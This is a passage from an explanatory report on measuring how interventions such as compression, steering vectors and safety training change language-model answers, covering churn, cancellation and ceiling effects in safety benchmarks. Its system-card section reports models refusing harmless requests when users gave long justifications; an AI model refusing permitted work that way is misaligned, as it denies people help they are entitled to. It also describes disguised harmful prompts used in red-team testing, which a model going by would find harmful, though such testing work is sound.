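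The direction matches the margin rule, but the same sentence must have pushed much harder in some situations than in others. At a confidence of 70% to 85%, the other three moves share at least 15%, so the second choice has at least 5% and the margin is at most ln(0.85/0.05), or 2.8. At 95% or above, the second choice has at most 5% and the margin is at least 2.9. A constant push that failed on any case in the lower range would therefore have failed on every case in the top range. In fact, the sentence failed on 7.5% of the lower range and succeeded on most of the top range.

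Low confidence in this study also doesn't always mean indecision. At a cut where the eventual move has a probability of 5%, the model may give several moves similar probabilities, or it may strongly favor a different move that it later abandons. Confidence also rises as the reasoning goes on, and the sentence changes the move less often at later cuts. The correlation between confidence and switching was −0.42, but it shrank to −0.18 when Okcu and colleagues controlled for the position of the cut. Much of the apparent effect of confidence may therefore reflect how much reasoning the model had already written.

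An item with a small margin can flip under almost any disturbance, so the controls matter as much as the main result. A neutral sentence of similar form that named no move changed the leading move in 9.6% of cuts, far less often than the misleading sentence did, which shows that most of the misleading sentence's effect came from its content. A different intervention in the same study failed such a check. Adding a steering vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, and a random vector of the same size did so equally often. Without a control of this kind, an evaluator who reports flips on undecided cases can't tell whether the technique worked or whether a random change would have had the same effect.

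### Business decisions under pressure

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) gave four models 20 business decisions, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one scenario, tests at a food plant show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can halt production or carry on and monitor. Park asked each question 50 times without added pressure and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders, a financial crisis and competitors. Park counted a *reversal* when a model chose the cautious option at least half the time without added pressure but less than half the time with it.

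The four models were Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as an assistant, and two small commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table covers only the decisions on which each model initially favoured caution. The changes in log-odds are calculated from the average rates. Because both commercial models chose caution in all 1,000 of their baseline answers, their starting rate is set at 99.7%, about the lowest rate consistent with that result.

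| Model | Cautious choices before | Cautious choices under pressure | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before assistant training | 58% | 43% | 15 | 0.6 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama, after assistant training | 92% | 82% | 10 | 0.9 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 74% | 26 | at least 4.8 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 2 | at least 1.9 | 1 of 60 |

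The undecided Llama model had the most reversals, partly because of how a reversal is defined. A model that starts at 58% has to lose only a little over 8 points to count as reversed. Even without pressure, an item with a true rate of 58% would appear to reverse in about one in ten fresh sets of 50 samples. GPT-5 mini moved most in percentage points, although it started out completely settled. The Llama model moved least of the four models in log-odds.

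Park explains the rarity of reversals in the trained models by the distance that they would have to travel. The minimum distance from a baseline rate *p* to an even split, measured in nats, is

distance = −½ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*))

This contains the same *p*(1 − *p*) as the approximation for a small push. The distance is 0.51 at 90%, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. The trained Llama model favoured caution on 19 decisions. Its baseline answers had varied on 12 of them, and at least one kind of pressure reversed 4 of those 12. No pressure reversed any of the other 7, where its baseline answers had been unanimous. This agrees with the prediction, but four reversals placed at random among the 19 decisions would all fall in the group of 12 about one time in eight.

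The commercial models show more clearly that a case's distance from undecided does not fully determine how far it moves. GPT-5 mini's baseline answers were unanimous on every decision. Under pressure, it still chose caution 99% of the time in decisions about honesty and 96% in decisions about physical safety, but only 30% in decisions about the welfare of third parties. Claude reversed in only one of its 60 combinations of decision and pressure. The averages imply that it chose the commercial option almost every time in that combination, and it never did so in the other 59.

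The pressure may have been much stronger for some decisions than for others, or the baseline rates may have differed in a way 50 samples could not reveal, since rates of 99% and 99.9999% will both usually produce 50 identical answers. Either way, an evaluator who had dropped the unanimous decisions as uninformative would have dropped every decision on which GPT-5 mini changed its answer.

### Household robots with no default choice

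Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Robot Values*, tested ten image-interpreting models that robotics researchers use for planning. Each test case showed a scene in a home and several actions a robot could take, each serving a different value. In one scene, a woman is crouching in tears against a hallway wall and there is water on the floor. The robot can mop the floor or comfort her. They recorded each model's default choice over five runs, shuffling the order of the actions. Then they told the model which value to put first and checked whether it picked a matching action.

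The ten models chose correctly in 65.3% to 79.7% of cases when the requested value was the one the model already favoured, in 13.4% to 24.6% when it conflicted with the default, and in 26.0% to 36.0% when the five default runs had ended in a tie.

The tied cases fall in between, but this is little evidence that they moved most, because Han and colleagues measured accuracy after the instruction, not the change it caused. An instruction with no effect would produce the same order. The model would still choose its favoured value when that was the one requested, rarely choose the requested value when the two conflicted, and sometimes choose it in tied cases. On conflicting requests, six of the ten models scored below the roughly 20% expected from random picking, so the instruction may have had very little effect there. To measure the movement, an evaluator would need to know how often each model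 chose the requested value before the instruction.

The same study includes one before-and-after comparison, in which Han and colleagues trained one of the models, Qwen3-VL-2B, to follow such instructions. Its accuracy on conflicting requests rose from 18.0% to 77.8%, and most of the overall improvement came from these cases. That rise is a shift of about 2.8 in log-odds, and a shift of that size has its greatest effect on items that start near 20%. As in the earlier calculation, an intervention this strong moves cases decided against it more than evenly split cases. A test restricted to cases where the original model was evenly split would have missed most of the improvement.

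### Defining a selective effect

Nikas and colleagues looked for steering vectors that affect a model's judgement of ambiguous sentences more than its judgement of clear ones. They used pairs such as "John and Anna are married", which could mean that they are married to each other or to other people, and "John and Anna are married to each other". They recorded the model's internal activity on both sentences of each pair and averaged the differences over many pairs, giving a vector that points from clear to ambiguous.

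To test a vector, they asked the model whether a sentence was ambiguous and took the log-odds of "yes" against "no". They did this once with the vector added and once with it subtracted, and called the difference between the two results the steering effect. Then they defined

selectivity = average steering effect on ambiguous sentences − average steering effect on clear sentences

The definition of selectivity uses log-odds, so an intervention that shifts every sentence's log-odds by the same amount has a selectivity of zero. Suppose that steering raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 73% on an ambiguous sentence and from 1% to 2.7% on its clear partner. In percentage points, the vector seems to act almost entirely on the ambiguous sentence. In log-odds, both effects are about 1, so the selectivity is zero. Using log-odds therefore removes the most obvious artefact of a comparison in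 percentage points.

Using log-odds doesn't remove the scale problem altogether. Loftus's argument applies to log-odds as much as to any other scale, unless there is reason to think that equal steps in log-odds correspond to equal steps in whatever the vector changes inside the model. There is some reason to think so for a choice between "yes" and "no", because the log-odds are the difference between the two scores. But the vector is added in the lower-middle layers, far from those scores, and the researchers averaged over strengths from 0.1% to 200% of the typical size of the model's internal activity. At the upper end, the vector is twice as large as the activity it is added to, so a proportional response is unlikely.

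Selectivity can also be positive if a vector has no effect on ambiguous sentences but makes the model less likely to call clear ones ambiguous. Reporting the average effects on ambiguous and clear sentences separately, alongside their difference, would show when this happens. Nikas and colleagues also chose to steer at the layer with the highest selectivity, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. They describe the selective effect as weak.

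Finally, the two groups of sentences differ in how ambiguous they are to people, but the model may not be undecided about the same sentences. An evaluator could adapt the definition by grouping sentences by the model's baseline probability of "yes" and comparing the groups' average shifts in log-odds. A difference in these shifts would be better evidence of a special effect on undecided cases than any gap in percentage points, provided the evaluator had enough samples, or direct access to the probabilities, to measure log-odds near 0% and 100%.

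## What does an average score hide?

An average score can hide an intervention's effect in two ways. *Dilution* occurs when the intervention has a real effect on a few items, but the evaluator averages it over many others that the intervention cannot change. *Cancellation* occurs when gains on some items offset losses on others, so the average barely changes even if many answers do. Testing only undecided cases will reveal a diluted effect, but often not a cancelled one.

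If the model gives one answer per item, then

change in accuracy = share of items turned from wrong to right − share turned from right to wrong

The sum of the same two shares is the *churn*, the proportion of items whose result changed in either direction. In this example of dilution, only the 50 undecided items respond:

| Items | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
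| 950 settled | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| 50 undecided | 20 | 0 | +40 points |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 0 | +2 points |

Large changes in opposite directions can produce the same average gain, as in this example of cancellation:

| Items | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 on physics | 20 | 120 | −20 points |
| 500 on law | 140 | 20 | +24 points |
| All 1,000 | 160 | 140 | +2 points |

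Churn is 2% in the dilution example and 30% in the cancellation example. Splitting the results by subject exposes the cancellation here, but only because the evaluator picked a split that matters. Counting gains and losses separately exposes it without requiring the evaluator to guess which split matters.

Some answers change by chance, which complicates counting. Two runs of an unchanged model on an item with a solve rate of *p* will give different results with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% for an evenly split item. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, about 44 answers would change between two runs of the same chatbot, 22 in each direction, and 25 of the 44 would be among the 50 undecided requests. All 44 count towards the churn, so an evaluator who reports churn needs to know how much of it an unchanged model would produce.

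### Two updates to small models

Cacioli found the loss of reliable answers between two versions of Llama 3, described earlier, in a larger study of this problem. The 2,000 questions came from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, with 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. The study compared Llama 3 and 3.1, with 8 billion parameters each, and Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, with 7 and 8 billion. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

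To decide which questions had changed, Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where it shows whether a patient's score has moved by more than the measurement error of the questionnaire. For a question, the index is

index = (new solve rate − old solve rate) / *S*

Here *S* is the standard error of the difference between the two versions, which is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Each version's own error is SD × √(1 − *r*), where SD is the spread of solve rates across all questions and *r* is the reliability, which Cacioli estimated by repeatedly splitting the ten answers into halves and comparing the halves. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. The smallest detectable change was 17 percentage points for Llama and 11 for Qwen. Since ten answers give solve rates in steps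 of 10 points, at least two answers in ten must change to reach either limit.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average solve rate | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions excluded | 1,048 | 1,348 |
| Questions analysed | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved | 34% | 47% |
| No reliable change | 38% | 14% |
| Reliably worse | 28% | 39% |

The last three rows leave out the questions on which both versions scored exactly 0% or 100%, more than half of the test in each pair. Of all 2,000 questions, 79% showed no reliable change for Llama and 72% for Qwen, so the benchmark as a whole was fairly stable.

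This exclusion differs from choosing a marginal band because it uses the results of both versions. A question that the old version always failed stays in the analysis only if the new version solves it at least once. The rule therefore removes many questions because their results did not change, which raises the percentages of change among the rest. Selecting questions by the baseline model's results alone avoids this.

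The sizes of the changes show, without any threshold, that gains and losses partly cancel. Among the analysed questions, the average change was 31 points for Llama and 67 for Qwen, counting both rises and falls as positive. If the excluded questions did not change, Llama's 1.6-point rise was the difference between 8.2 points of gains and 6.6 points of losses, and Qwen's 2.8-point rise was the difference between 12.3 and 9.5. These totals contain some sampling noise.

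Part of the cancellation came from gains in some subjects offsetting losses in others. Llama 3.1 improved on more questions than it got worse on in economics, law and psychology, but in physics it improved on only about two for every three that it got worse on. Qwen 3 had net gains in economics, psychology and physics and a net loss in law. Someone who chose Llama 3.1 for physics because of its higher average would have picked the worse version. Across the 431 questions that Cacioli could analyse in both pairs, the correlation between the changes from the two updates was only 0.11, so a shared set of unstable questions cannot explain most of the changes.

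### How much of that churn was noise?

The index uses one value of *S* for every question, although sampling error is much larger for undecided questions than for settled ones. If a question has a true solve rate of 50% in both versions, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time, and the rule will wrongly report a reliable change. The same mistake happens about a quarter of the time at 90% and less than 1% of the time at 99%. Cacioli lists the single error estimate as a limitation but considers it conservative, because separate estimates for each level of difficulty produced even more reliable changes. However, these error rates suggest that the single estimate produces too many reliable changes for undecided questions.

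Cacioli also checked the counts by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times. In 95% of the shuffles, the number of improvements or deteriorations was at most 229 for Llama and 299 for Qwen. The real counts were 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations for Llama, and 306 improvements and 254 deteriorations for Qwen, so Qwen's deteriorations were within the range that shuffling could produce.

Qwen's losses may still be real. If a coin toss decided whether each of the 560 changed Qwen questions counted as a gain or a loss, the 95% limit would be about 299, which matches the reported limit. The shuffling therefore seems to test whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other, not whether the questions changed at all. Because gains and losses add up to 560, they could never both exceed 299.

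The Llama counts are also inconsistent. The 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations add up to 591 changed questions, but other parts of the study give 426. The breakdown by difficulty fits only 426, because 591 would require 323 changed questions in the middle range, which contained 311. Tossing a coin for each of 426 questions also gives a limit of about 230, close to the reported 229. The study's percentages for the full benchmark imply 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, both below that limit. On those figures, about 23% of the analysed Llama questions improved and 22% got worse, instead of 34% and 28%.

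The size of the shifts is better evidence that the churn was real. About 300 of the 426 Llama questions that changed moved by at least four answers in ten. Chance alone would produce only about 110 such shifts, even if all 952 questions were evenly split. For Qwen, about 470 questions moved that far, and chance could account for at most about 75. Regression to the mean may partly explain why low scores rose and high scores fell, but it cannot explain shifts this large on so many questions.

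For the Llama pair, Cacioli then compared the index with greedy scoring, the usual practice of recording one answer per question at temperature zero. Greedy scoring showed a change on 329 questions, but the index found no reliable change on 83 of them. Greedy scoring also missed 179 of the 425 questions that the index classed as changed. It registers only a change in the leading answer, so it usually misses a fall in the solve rate from 90% to 60%. Because the index itself is unreliable for undecided questions, these figures measure disagreement between the two methods, not the error rate of greedy scoring. Cacioli tested only two pairs of small models, both in compressed form, and leaves open whether the results extend to the largest models.

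### Answers that flip when a model is compressed

Compressing a model is supposed to leave its behaviour unchanged. The most common method, quantization, stores the model's internal numbers with fewer digits to save memory. Developers usually check that accuracy has barely changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks, mainly with Llama 2 and Yi chat models. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. This figure excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have made it 1.2 to 1.4 times as large on multiple-choice tests.

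The flips occurred mainly on questions where the model was nearly undecided. Dutta and colleagues measured the gap in probability between a model's top two options. In the case they plotted, a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B on the exam benchmark MMLU, answers changed far more often when this gap was small. Easier benchmarks also had fewer flips. The harshest scheme flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU but only 3% to 6% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

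Small margins also help explain why gains and losses nearly balance. The 70-billion-parameter model's average gap on MMLU was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. Compression changed 5.0% of its correct answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. This difference helps make up for the wrong answers that change to another wrong option, which don't raise accuracy. If a model with these rates starts at 60% accuracy, it loses 3.0 points from changed correct answers. Changed wrong answers make up another 5.3% of all questions, and if between a third and a half of them become correct, the model gains 1.8 to 2.6 points. Accuracy then falls by about a point or less, while roughly 5% of questions switch between right and wrong.

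*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) compares reward models before and after compression. A reward model scores other models' responses, for example to choose the best of several. The comparison uses 2,985 pairs of responses, and the correct decision is to give the better response in each pair the higher score. In one reward model, the decisions that flipped after compression cancelled out almost perfectly. Reward models produce a score without drawing words at random, so sampling noise doesn't contribute to the flips. NF4, FP4 and INT4 in the table are different ways of storing a number in four bits.

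| Reward model and compression | Turned wrong | Turned right | Change in accuracy | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NF4 | 60 | 59 | −0.03 points | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, INT4 | 258 | 110 | −4.96 points | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, FP4 | 265 | 101 | −5.49 points | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, NF4 | 21 | 15 | −0.20 points | 1.2% |

Flips do not always cancel, as the two rows for Qwen3-0.6B show. Whether they cancel depends on how many right and wrong decisions are close to the boundary and how far compression moves them.

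Shewale and colleagues modelled compression as random noise added to the margin *m*, the difference between the two scores. If the noise has a typical size σ and follows a bell curve, then

probability of a flip = Φ(−|*m*|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of zero has a 50% chance of flipping, one with a margin of σ has a 16% chance, and one with a margin of 2σ has about a 2% chance. Across 30 combinations of reward model and compression method, between 89% and 100% of flips occurred at margins below 2σ. Under NF4, 25% of the smallest Qwen model's decisions lay in this range and only 7% of the largest model's, which helps to explain why compression disturbed the small model more. The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations, typically by 20% to 45%. It failed in the other direction for some chat models that Shewale and colleagues used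 as judges. One of them flipped 37.6% of its decisions against a prediction of 23.6%.

Testing only cases with small margins would have shown the damage to Qwen3-0.6B more clearly, but not the changes in the Llama model. Nearly all of the Llama model's flips were at small margins, with 60 in one direction and 59 in the other, so its average over those cases would also have barely changed. A disturbance that raises margins as often as it lowers them will flip similar numbers of undecided cases in each direction. An evaluator who reports only the average over undecided cases may therefore miss all of these changes.

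Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives a more general formula for small disturbances. Felicio made 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models and counted how often the most likely next token changed. With margins measured in log-odds,

share of decisions flipped ≈ ½ × density of margins near zero × average size of the shift

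The density is the share of decisions per unit of margin just above zero. If it is 0.2 and the average shift is 0.3, about 3% of decisions flip, which is half of 0.2 × 0.3. The product is halved because only a shift towards the boundary can flip a decision, and compression pushed fragile decisions towards it almost exactly half the time. For a given model and type of text, the number of flips was related to the overall change in the model's probabilities in nearly the same way across nine kinds of disturbance, including random noise. This is another reason to compare an intervention's flips with those from a random disturbance.

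The number of flips is a poor measure of harm. If the probability of an answer falls from 51% to 49%, the answer flips at temperature zero, but users who receive sampled answers are hardly affected. Dutta and colleagues call flips only a warning and looked for visible damage in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations graded by GPT-4. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 7.43 out of 10 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 after it. Some compressed versions of smaller models scored higher than the originals, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the grading. The same noise could account for part of the losses.

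Flips matter more when another system acts on each decision. Shewale and colleagues used the Llama reward model to choose the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem. Compressing the model changed its benchmark accuracy by only 0.03 points, but the compressed version chose a different solution on at least a third of the problems. Most of the new choices had the same final answer as the old ones, and the final answer changed on 4.5% of the problems. They could not establish whether the compressed version's choices were more or less accurate.

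### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

A steering vector is meant to push every item in the same direction, so the technique partly fails if its effects on different items cancel out. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to examine this item by item. They used 40 sets of two-option questions, each about one trait, such as willingness to accept correction. They built each vector by averaging differences in internal activity, as with the vectors for ambiguous sentences described earlier, but here they compared two versions of each question, one ending in the desired answer and one ending in the other answer. They then added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the log-odds of the desired answer on new questions. An item's *steerability* is the slope of its log-odds against the strength.

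The average slope was positive for many traits, but every set contained questions with a negative slope, where the vector made the desired answer less likely. In several sets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. Tan and colleagues measured log-odds, so the limited room for probabilities to change near 0% or 100% cannot explain this. But a negative slope can be tiny, and it doesn't mean that the model's answer changed. If a vector had no consistent effect, we would expect about half of the slopes to be negative. In some sets, however, the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them below zero, which suggests that the vector had opposite effects on different questions rather than a weak effect overall.

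One source of opposing effects was the label on the desired answer. For some traits a vector worked better when that answer was "A", and for others when it was "B". "Yes" and "No" showed similar differences. Labels explained much of the variation for some traits and little for others. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they built the vectors, so the imbalance was not in the training data. Suppose that a vector adds 0.3 to the log-odds of the desired answer and 1.5 to the log-odds of "B" on every question. Where "B" is the desired answer, its log-odds rise by 1.8, which takes an evenly split question to 86%. Where "A" is the desired answer, its log-odds fall by 1.2, which takes an evenly split question to 23%. With equal numbers of both, the average shift is 0.3 in the intended direction, but half of the questions move the wrong way. Reporting the two labels separately would reveal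 the problem, whereas selecting undecided questions would not.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 of these traits with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. All seven produced a positive average effect, but the vectors moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% for the most reliable trait to 50% for the least reliable. No kind of prompt was clearly better than the others, which suggests that the trait matters more than the prompt.

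Researchers make a vector by averaging the differences inside the model between the two answers to each question. The same study links reliability to how closely these differences agree in direction. When they point in similar directions, less of each difference cancels in the average, and the vector represents most of the questions well. Traits with closer agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Reliability was also higher when the model's activity for desired and undesired answers formed two clearly separate groups along the vector's direction.

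Braun's longer account of this work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), found that vectors for the more reliable traits also needed fewer examples to settle on a stable direction. Before testing any answers, an evaluator could use these measurements to predict which traits will be hard to steer. But the measurements come from one small model, and they compare whole traits, so they cannot identify which questions will move the wrong way. Braun's explanation is that a single direction is too simple to represent some traits. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) adds that a model may represent a concept internally and still not respond to a vector for it. Across 24 groups of concepts, steering worked better when a concept's internal representation lined up directly with the words the model could output.

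Making the vector stronger does not solve the problem. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) set the strength for each prompt by how closely it matched the vector. At their usual strengths of 3 to 4, steering still failed on about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 shifted the log-odds on almost every prompt, but the model's text often became incoherent or went off topic.

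Even the figure of a quarter is optimistic. Becker and colleagues tried ten vectors on each of ten traits, and the best vector for each trait moved an average of 74% of prompts in the intended direction. That vector was often built for a different trait, and the vector built for the trait itself moved only 57% on average. Their threshold for an effective push was also low, at 0.2 in log-odds. A shift of that size moves an evenly split prompt from 50% to 55% and a settled one from 99% to 99.2%, so a prompt can count as successfully steered even though users would almost never see a different answer.

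## How do ceilings and floors distort claims about safety training?

A shift too small to notice on one settled prompt is also too small to notice on a test made up of settled prompts. Suppose the baseline model responds properly 99.9% of the time on each of 300 items. An intervention that adds 1 to the log-odds of every item raises that rate to 99.96%, and one that subtracts 1 lowers it to 99.73%. The harmful intervention still has a 44% chance of producing no failures on the 300 items. On items that started at 50%, the same two interventions would move the rate to 73% and 27%, respectively.

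A test has a *ceiling effect* when scores are so close to the top of the scale that real differences barely show, and a *floor effect* when this happens at the bottom. The two often coincide in safety testing, because a proper response rate near 100% means a failure rate near zero. Evaluators call a test *saturated* when current models all score close to the best possible result.

Scores near a ceiling or floor can lead to false conclusions about safety training. Two methods may look equally good because both reach 99.9%, even though one has a much stronger effect on the model. A later change may look harmless because the score stays the same, even if it weakens that effect. People may also conclude that a problem is solved, when a near-perfect score shows only that the model handles the kind of item in the test.

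### Half a point or half the failures

An intervention that raises the rate of proper responses from 99.0% to 99.5% gains half a percentage point and halves the failure rate, from 1.0% to 0.5%. It raises the log-odds of a proper response by about 0.7, and the same increase would take an item from 50% to 67%.

The half-point figure better describes how many people benefit, since it means five more proper responses in every 1,000 requests like those in the test. If training also makes the model refuse an extra 2% of harmless requests, and harmless requests are far more common, the added refusals will affect many more people than the improvement will.

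The halving is fairer when the number of failures matters, for example because a team has to review each one, or when an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker needs on average 100 attempts to get a harmful response at a 1% failure rate, and 200 at 0.5%.

A claim that safety training halved the failure rate also requires enough failures to support it. On a test of 200 prompts, a fall from 1.0% to 0.5% means one failure instead of two. On 1,000 prompts, it means five instead of ten. Even if the two versions were equally safe, 15 failures would split at least that unevenly between them about 30% of the time.

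The GPT-5 system card reports results on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, that can be described as little change or as a large improvement. On prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking gave unsafe output 0.5% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the older model o3. On prompts about violence, the rates were 0.1% and 0.8%. OpenAI wrote that the new model "generally performs on par" with the old one, which is reasonable in percentage points, since no category changed by more than one point. But failures fell by two-thirds in the first category and by seven-eighths in the second, and they also fell in the other two categories. OpenAI published these figures without margins of error, so some of the difference may be noise.

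The same card contains a relative figure that is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was 69% less common among free users of gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the reduction could have affected one response in ten or one in ten thousand. Publishing both models' rates would let readers calculate the absolute and relative reductions.

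### Harder tests for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a chatbot model, describes an attempt to deal with a saturated test. Anthropic's standard safety test contained about 6,000 handwritten prompts. Some were harmful requests, where the model should not give the harmful help, and the rest were benign requests on sensitive subjects, where it should not refuse. Recent models did almost perfectly on both kinds. Anthropic still found the test useful for spotting clear regressions, but not for finding smaller changes or areas to improve.

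The company therefore generated 140,000 new prompts, half harmful and half benign, covering 14 of the 15 topics in the standard test. It made the harmful requests harder by disguising their intent. In one example, a request to recruit vulnerable teenagers into sex work became a question about offering young people housing and jobs while "maintaining communication control". It made the benign requests harder by adding academic framing and elaborate justifications, which might make an innocent question look suspicious.

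On harmful requests, little changed. The table shows the share of responses that Anthropic's automated grading judged harmless.

| Model | Standard set, seven languages | Standard set, English only | Harder set, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99.64% | 99.11% | 99.18% |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.69% | 99.48% | 99.28% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95% | 98.60% | 98.40% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 98.70% | 99.00% | 98.62% |

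The first and last columns show that Opus 4.6 failed more than twice as often on the harder set as on the standard one, 0.82% of the time compared with 0.36%. But the middle column shows that it failed on 0.89% of the standard set's English prompts, so the harder prompts were no harder for it than ordinary English ones. The mix of languages had the opposite effect for Sonnet 4.5. The harder set looks easier than the standard set as a whole, but slightly harder than the standard set's English prompts.

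With a large enough sample, a small gap near the ceiling can be statistically significant without being important. On the harder set, Opus 4.5 had a statistically significant lead of 0.10 points over Opus 4.6, but when Anthropic's staff read the responses they found no meaningful difference in safety between the two.

The benign requests gave a very different picture. Here the figures are refusal rates, so lower is better.

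| Model | Standard set, seven languages | Standard set, English only | Harder set, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.68% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.83% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.26% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

Sonnet 4.5 refused least on the standard set and most on the harder one, where Opus 4.6 refused least. In English, the order of the models reversed completely, apart from a tie between Sonnet and Haiku on the standard set. A developer who chose a model by its standard refusal rate would have picked Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which both refused many harmless questions when the user explained at length why they were asking.

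The English-only figures again change the interpretation. Opus 4.5's refusals in English almost quadrupled on the harder set, although its overall rate was 0.83% on both sets. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 improved because the harder set is only in English and omits questions about high-yield explosives, a topic on which the model was more cautious. Language accounts for about half of the fall, from 0.68% to 0.37%. The missing topic may account for the rest, or the added justifications may have made this model less likely to refuse.

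Anthropic also explains that Sonnet 4.5 did so badly because it tended to treat long, detailed justifications as attempts to fake legitimacy. When a supposed medical student described a hospital placement at length and then asked which symptoms suggest chemical exposure, Sonnet declined and listed the parts of the story it considered suspicious, while Opus 4.6 answered. The difficulty of a prompt therefore depends partly on the model, since the long preamble made this question hard for Sonnet but not for Opus.

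Which model refuses fewer harmless requests in practice depends on how people write them. If the English standard prompts are typical of plain requests and the harder prompts are typical of elaborate ones, Sonnet 4.5 refuses less often than Opus 4.6 only when fewer than about 4% of harmless requests come with an elaborate justification.

The two sets can also lead to different conclusions about an intervention. Anthropic tested each model with and without extended thinking, which lets the model reason at greater length before it replies. On the standard benign set, extended thinking changed Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate from 0.10% to 0.07%, which is within the margin of error. On the harder set, it cut refusals from 11.69% to 5.32%. An evaluator with only the standard set would have concluded that extended thinking did not affect refusals, because there were almost no refusals to remove.

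Extended thinking reduced Haiku 4.5's failures on harmful requests from 1.55% to 1.05% on the standard set but raised them from 0.95% to 1.81% on the harder set. Both changes are well outside the margins of error. The disguised intent of the harder prompts may have caused the reversal, but the difference in languages between the sets can't be ruled out because Anthropic did not publish the effect of thinking separately for each language.

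### How the companies replaced their saturated tests

OpenAI had run into the same problem in August 2025. In the GPT-5 card, it reported results on its old set of disallowed requests but said it planned to replace them soon with results on a harder set, called Production Benchmarks. The new set contains conversations representative of real use, most with several exchanges between the user and the model, and OpenAI warned readers to expect lower scores.

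On the new set, gpt-5-main did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for illicit advice, both violent and non-violent, and significantly worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation. Researchers who read the sexual exploitation failures judged them to be low-severity violations. But on the old set, the differences between gpt-5-thinking and o3 that OpenAI commented on were noise. By 2026 OpenAI was pairing a set of difficult conversations with an estimate from past ChatGPT traffic, as in the GPT-5.6 card.

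In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that it had stopped using its harder sets because recent models quickly reached the ceiling on both the harmful and the benign prompts. The 140,000 generated prompts had added little information beyond the much smaller standard set. The company now relies on its policy experts to keep revising the standard prompts as threats and usage change.

Anthropic also changed the model that grades each response, and the choice of grader can itself create a ceiling. The old grader, Claude Sonnet 4, tended to give scores at the extremes. The new one, Claude Opus 4.6, gives more scores in the middle of the scale, so the test now detects moderate violations that the old grader may have passed as harmless. Earlier models may therefore have seemed perfect partly because the old grader missed small faults.

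Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% on single harmful requests, compared with 99.64% for Opus 4.6 seven months earlier. The measured failure rate is about 15 times as high, but Anthropic changed the prompts and the grader between the two tests, so the rates are not directly comparable. The grading is also deliberately strict. In one scenario, the model declined to name a dose of a drug for injection and then explained how to make an injection safer. Many responses that the grader counted as failures actively discouraged drug use.

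Strict grading leaves room to measure an intervention's effect, but it also changes what counts as a failure, so comparing two models under the same grader is much safer than interpreting 5.33% as a rate of serious harm.

A single model's reported score can change between publications. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.51% for Claude Fable 5 on its chat website, claude.ai. In September, Anthropic reported 99.54% for the same model on the same website. Failures had apparently fallen by more than two-thirds without any new safety training. The company attributes such differences to routine updates of the evaluation. Near a ceiling, a change in the test can easily exceed the effect of an intervention, so evaluators need to rerun the baseline model on the current test instead of copying its old score.

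### One instruction, tested in short and long exchanges

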